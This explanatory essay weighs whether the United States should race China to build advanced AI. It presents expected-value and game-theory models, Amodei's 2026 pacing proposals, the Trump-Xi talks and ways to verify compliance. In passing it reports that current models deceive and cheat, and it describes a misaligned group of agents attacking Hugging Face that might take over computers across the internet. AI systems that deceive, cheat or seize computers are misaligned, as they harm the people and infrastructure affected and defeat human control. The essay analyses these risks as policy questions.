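Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. In their illustration, a country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but could struggle against one at level 29. The leader would also have to keep its lead. AI companies generally score 2 or 3 on a five-point scale of computer security, where 5 means being able to stop the best-resourced states, so a rival might steal the model. A desperate rival could also sabotage the data centre or fire missiles at it. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from an enemy with superintelligence.

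Defenders of the premise can reply that an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system quickly builds a better one, might widen a small lead before anyone could steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that developers would also be most likely to lose control of their AI during such an explosion, and if they did, they would have no advantage to use.

Anthropic takes an intermediate position. It rejects the idea of a point at which one side wins for good, but expects a lead in chips to compound because better AI helps to build better AI. The argument for accepting a serious danger to be first depends on whether the lack of a final victory matters more than the compounding lead. If the contest never ends, a country that falls behind for a year may be able to recover, so it has less reason to accept that danger.

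### The outcome is much worse if the rival is first

Anthropic argues that whoever leads in AI will shape its rules, and that a Chinese lead would spread automated repression. Its example of the military danger is Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure.

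Critics mostly object to what the argument assumes about the United States. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator there. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed America would use its lead to establish a safety regime, but the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about alignment. Karnofsky wrote in Cold Takes that there was no government he felt great about.

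These objections reduce the difference between the two outcomes but do not eliminate it, since an imperfect democracy may still do much less harm than a one-party state. The size of the difference also depends on who is judging, since people in countries that neither power threatens or protects may see little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore separate the claim that racing serves a country's own interests from the claim that it is right for the world.

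### Racing raises the chance of being first

A country can improve its chances in the race by speeding itself up or by slowing its rival down. Anthropic emphasises slowing the rival. It cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra (2025), who represented Anthropic at a Senate hearing, called access to advanced chips the most significant factor that America could control.

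However, the controls do not completely block Chinese access to restricted chips. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. According to press reports that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This is possible because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

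Speeding up can also defeat its own purpose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one country races, the other concludes that it must race too, so a false belief that a race is under way may come true. Slowing the rival avoids some of this danger because nobody has to rush. But a government that expects to fall behind permanently may be more willing to fight, and Taiwan, whose status is already disputed, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

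### The added danger is smaller than the gain

If racing makes AI develop twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that safety tests achieve little if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails them. Solving alignment would not remove the other dangers of haste, such as a preventive war or a small group misusing AI that obeys it perfectly. Laws and international agreements take time, and better AI can speed them up only a little.

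Supporters of fast development answer that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Amodei makes this argument about 2023 but not about the present. He thinks a pause then would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks slowing down would be useful, because current models do deceive and cheat.

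A simple model shows how much extra danger a race could justify. Suppose success by one's own side is worth 1, success by the rival is worth v, and loss of control is worth 0. Without racing, one's own side has a chance q of being first, and the chance of losing control is r, whoever is first. Racing raises these chances to q + g and r + s.

value of not racing = (1 − r) × [q + (1 − q)·v]

value of racing = (1 − r − s) × [q + g + (1 − q − g)·v]

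Subtracting one from the other shows that racing is better only if:

(1 − r − s)·g·(1 − v) > s·(q + (1 − q)·v)

The left side is the benefit of beating the rival more often, which counts only if people keep control. The right side is the added chance of losing control, multiplied by the value of what would be lost.

For illustration, suppose q is 0.7, g is 0.15, r is 0.10, and the rival's success is half as good as one's own (v = 0.5). Not racing is worth 0.765. Racing is worth slightly more, 0.786, if it adds 5 percentage points to the risk of losing control, but only 0.740 if it adds 10.

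| Added risk of losing control (s) | Racing pays only if v is below |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 |

People who agree about China can therefore disagree about racing, because a few percentage points of added risk change whether racing is worthwhile. Researchers cannot estimate the risk nearly that precisely. Cold Takes reports an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, whose estimates of the existential risk from misaligned AI ranged from under 5% to over 95%.

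### What would change the answer

The next table starts from the middle row, where s is 0.05, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Racing pays only if v is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.65 |
| The rival also speeds up, which cuts g to 0.05 | 0.13 |
| The winner spends part of its lead on safety, which cuts s to 0.02 | 0.86 |
| The lead buys so much safety that racing reduces the overall risk (s = −0.02) | Racing pays for any v up to 1 |
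| Racing makes one's own regime worse, so its success is worth 0.9 | 0.14 |

The third and fourth rows give Aschenbrenner's case for racing. It requires the leading company to stop and use up its lead, although another American company may be only weeks behind. No company can use all of America's lead over China unless its domestic rivals slow down too.

The last row matters because secrecy and emergency powers often accompany a race. Even a 10% loss in the value of one's own success removes most of the argument for racing.

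A negative v means that the rival's victory would be worse than losing control of AI, which would justify accepting much more danger in order to race. With the same q, g and r, racing is worthwhile up to an added risk of about 7 percentage points when v is 0.5, 16 points when v is 0 and 26 points when v is −0.5. During the Cold War, some people expressed a similar preference with the slogan "better dead than red". But losing control of AI could kill everyone, including the people the rival would have oppressed, so few outcomes could be worse.

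If both countries race, their efforts can cancel out. Suppose that each country's race adds 15 points to its own chance of being first and 5 points to the shared risk of losing control. With v at 0.5, the outcomes are worth the following to the United States:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| United States races | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Whatever China does, the United States gains 0.02 by racing. China's figures follow the same pattern if it also values the other side's success at half its own. But both do worse if both race than if neither does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

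Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a similar table, then argue that the damage from a mutual race and doubts about decisive advantage make racing less attractive. On their revised numbers, a country gains nothing by racing alone, but it still does better to race if its rival does. Their case therefore depends on the claim that restraint by one side makes the other less likely to race. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

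### Skimping on safety, and the trust dilemma

The model above treats the added risk as a fixed number, but developers choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled that choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, and value a rival's safe success at 1 − e, which is the same quantity as v.

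If the teams know each other's skill and the leader is too careful, the second team will prefer to cut its own safety and overtake. The leader therefore limits its safety level to d/e, up to a maximum of 1, where d is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With the same lead, the chance of disaster rises to 80% if enmity is 1 and falls to zero if enmity is 0.2.

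This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a bigger lead allows more safety. But it also shows that fear of the rival increases the danger, because each side will sacrifice more safety the less it values the other's success. A low v therefore makes racing look attractive and also raises s. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can also increase the danger. So can knowing more about competitors' abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take risks.

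Katzke and Futerman make a related objection to treating the inputs as independent. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, winning the race is valuable, but rivals have more reason to attack before anyone builds it. A system that powerful would also be harder to control and more useful to a dictator.

They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. This can happen if the first country to race adds more to the risk of losing control than the second does, say 10 points rather than 5. The United States then gets 0.77 if neither races and 0.74 if it races alone, so it should hold back if it trusts China to do the same. If China is racing anyway, the United States gets 0.64 by joining in and 0.62 by holding back. Reliable information about the other side may be enough to prevent a race in a trust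 dilemma, while a prisoner's dilemma also requires some penalty for cheating.

### Amodei's proposals for pacing

In June 2026, Amodei still described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that used export controls against autocracies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By September he also wanted to slow down. The attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents might take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

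Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would help them do this, because the law makes some forms of coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

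According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 of the industry's employees had already asked for something similar in July, when they called for the US government to develop the ability to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The public seems to agree. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

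Other critics asked who should set the pace. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that the AI industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself, and noted that Amodei's concern had not led him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors have influence because the government can punish banks. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) wanted a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to decide.

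On 30 November, Amodei (2026) answered part of this criticism by outlining a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would make developers wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

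He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage that describes this delay as "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. But Anthropic's other research continued, and Lifland (2026), who works for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by only 2–3 days. Lifland expects that the proposed waiting period would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two months.

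Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety will take. Amodei's estimate of a year or two roughly matches the 12–24 month lead that Anthropic hopes to secure with tighter chip controls, so America might be able to get that time without China's agreement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any likely lead. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach a deal with China. He would resume research only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

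In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that America can safely take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei calls Anthropic's wider strategy a "race to the top", in which it builds leading models responsibly so that other companies copy its practices. But Mowshowitz objects that to lead, Anthropic also has to race toward superintelligence, which encourages the others to do the same.

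### American and Chinese talks in the autumn of 2026

President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in Washington on 25 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also agreed to a dialogue on its risks and benefits, which the White House said would meet by November. The plan included a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Such a channel could help if one country's agents attacked the other's computers by accident, because the victim might otherwise assume the attack was deliberate.

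The Trump-Xi summit produced no binding limits on AI. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump said he would not change the regulation of advanced AI.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. The presidents also agreed that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work.

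Anthropic argues that America will have more success in such talks if it has a large lead. The history of nuclear weapons gives this mixed support. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only America had the bomb. It agreed to ban nuclear tests above ground in 1963, when America was still well ahead, and to limit missiles in 1972, when it had roughly caught up.

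### Alternatives to racing

The least demanding alternative is to share safety research. No government wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish methods for keeping control. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. America gained from this even without a treaty, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. But some safety research also makes AI more useful, so sharing it could help a rival catch up.

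In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence instead. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, each country would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, first with covert methods and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but also start a war. If data centres became too secure to hack, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them because it had misjudged what a data centre was doing.

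The third option is an agreement to slow down. Governments could ban AI above a certain level of ability, limit the computing power developers can use for AI research, or require safety tests that both sides accept. A more ambitious version would put all advanced AI research under one international body, much as the 1946 plan would have done with dangerous atomic work.

### Checking compliance

The earlier table for the prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of how good the checks must be. If both countries hold back, the United States gets 0.77. If the United States cheats without being caught, it gets 0.79, but if China catches it and starts racing too, it gets 0.68. A 20% chance of detection would therefore be enough to deter cheating. If a secret project gained 25 points instead of 15, the checks would need to catch the project about 43% of the time. These figures assume that the rival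 finds out early enough to respond.

Large AI projects are fairly easy to find at present because they need many thousands of advanced chips, which come from a few manufacturers and run in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Governments could track chip sales, look for undeclared data centres by satellite, and compare a site's power use with the work its owner reports. Embedded evaluators and protected whistleblowers could reveal what the machines were doing.

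In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips regularly save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check the records against what the developer had declared. If a developer used a fraction f of its chips for forbidden work, the chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of n chips would be:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

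If 1% of the chips are in forbidden use, a sample of 23 gives inspectors about a 20% chance of detecting it and a sample of 300 gives them a 95% chance, however many chips the data centre has. The formula assumes that the records are genuine and that the inspectors know about the data centre, so they would still need to search for hidden data centres.

Checks on chips will also become less effective as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Suppose a forbidden model needs 100,000 chips today and the number falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, about 1,200 chips would be enough, and they would be much easier to hide. For this reason, Rendall and colleagues doubt that any restriction on computing power could keep superintelligence out of reach for good.
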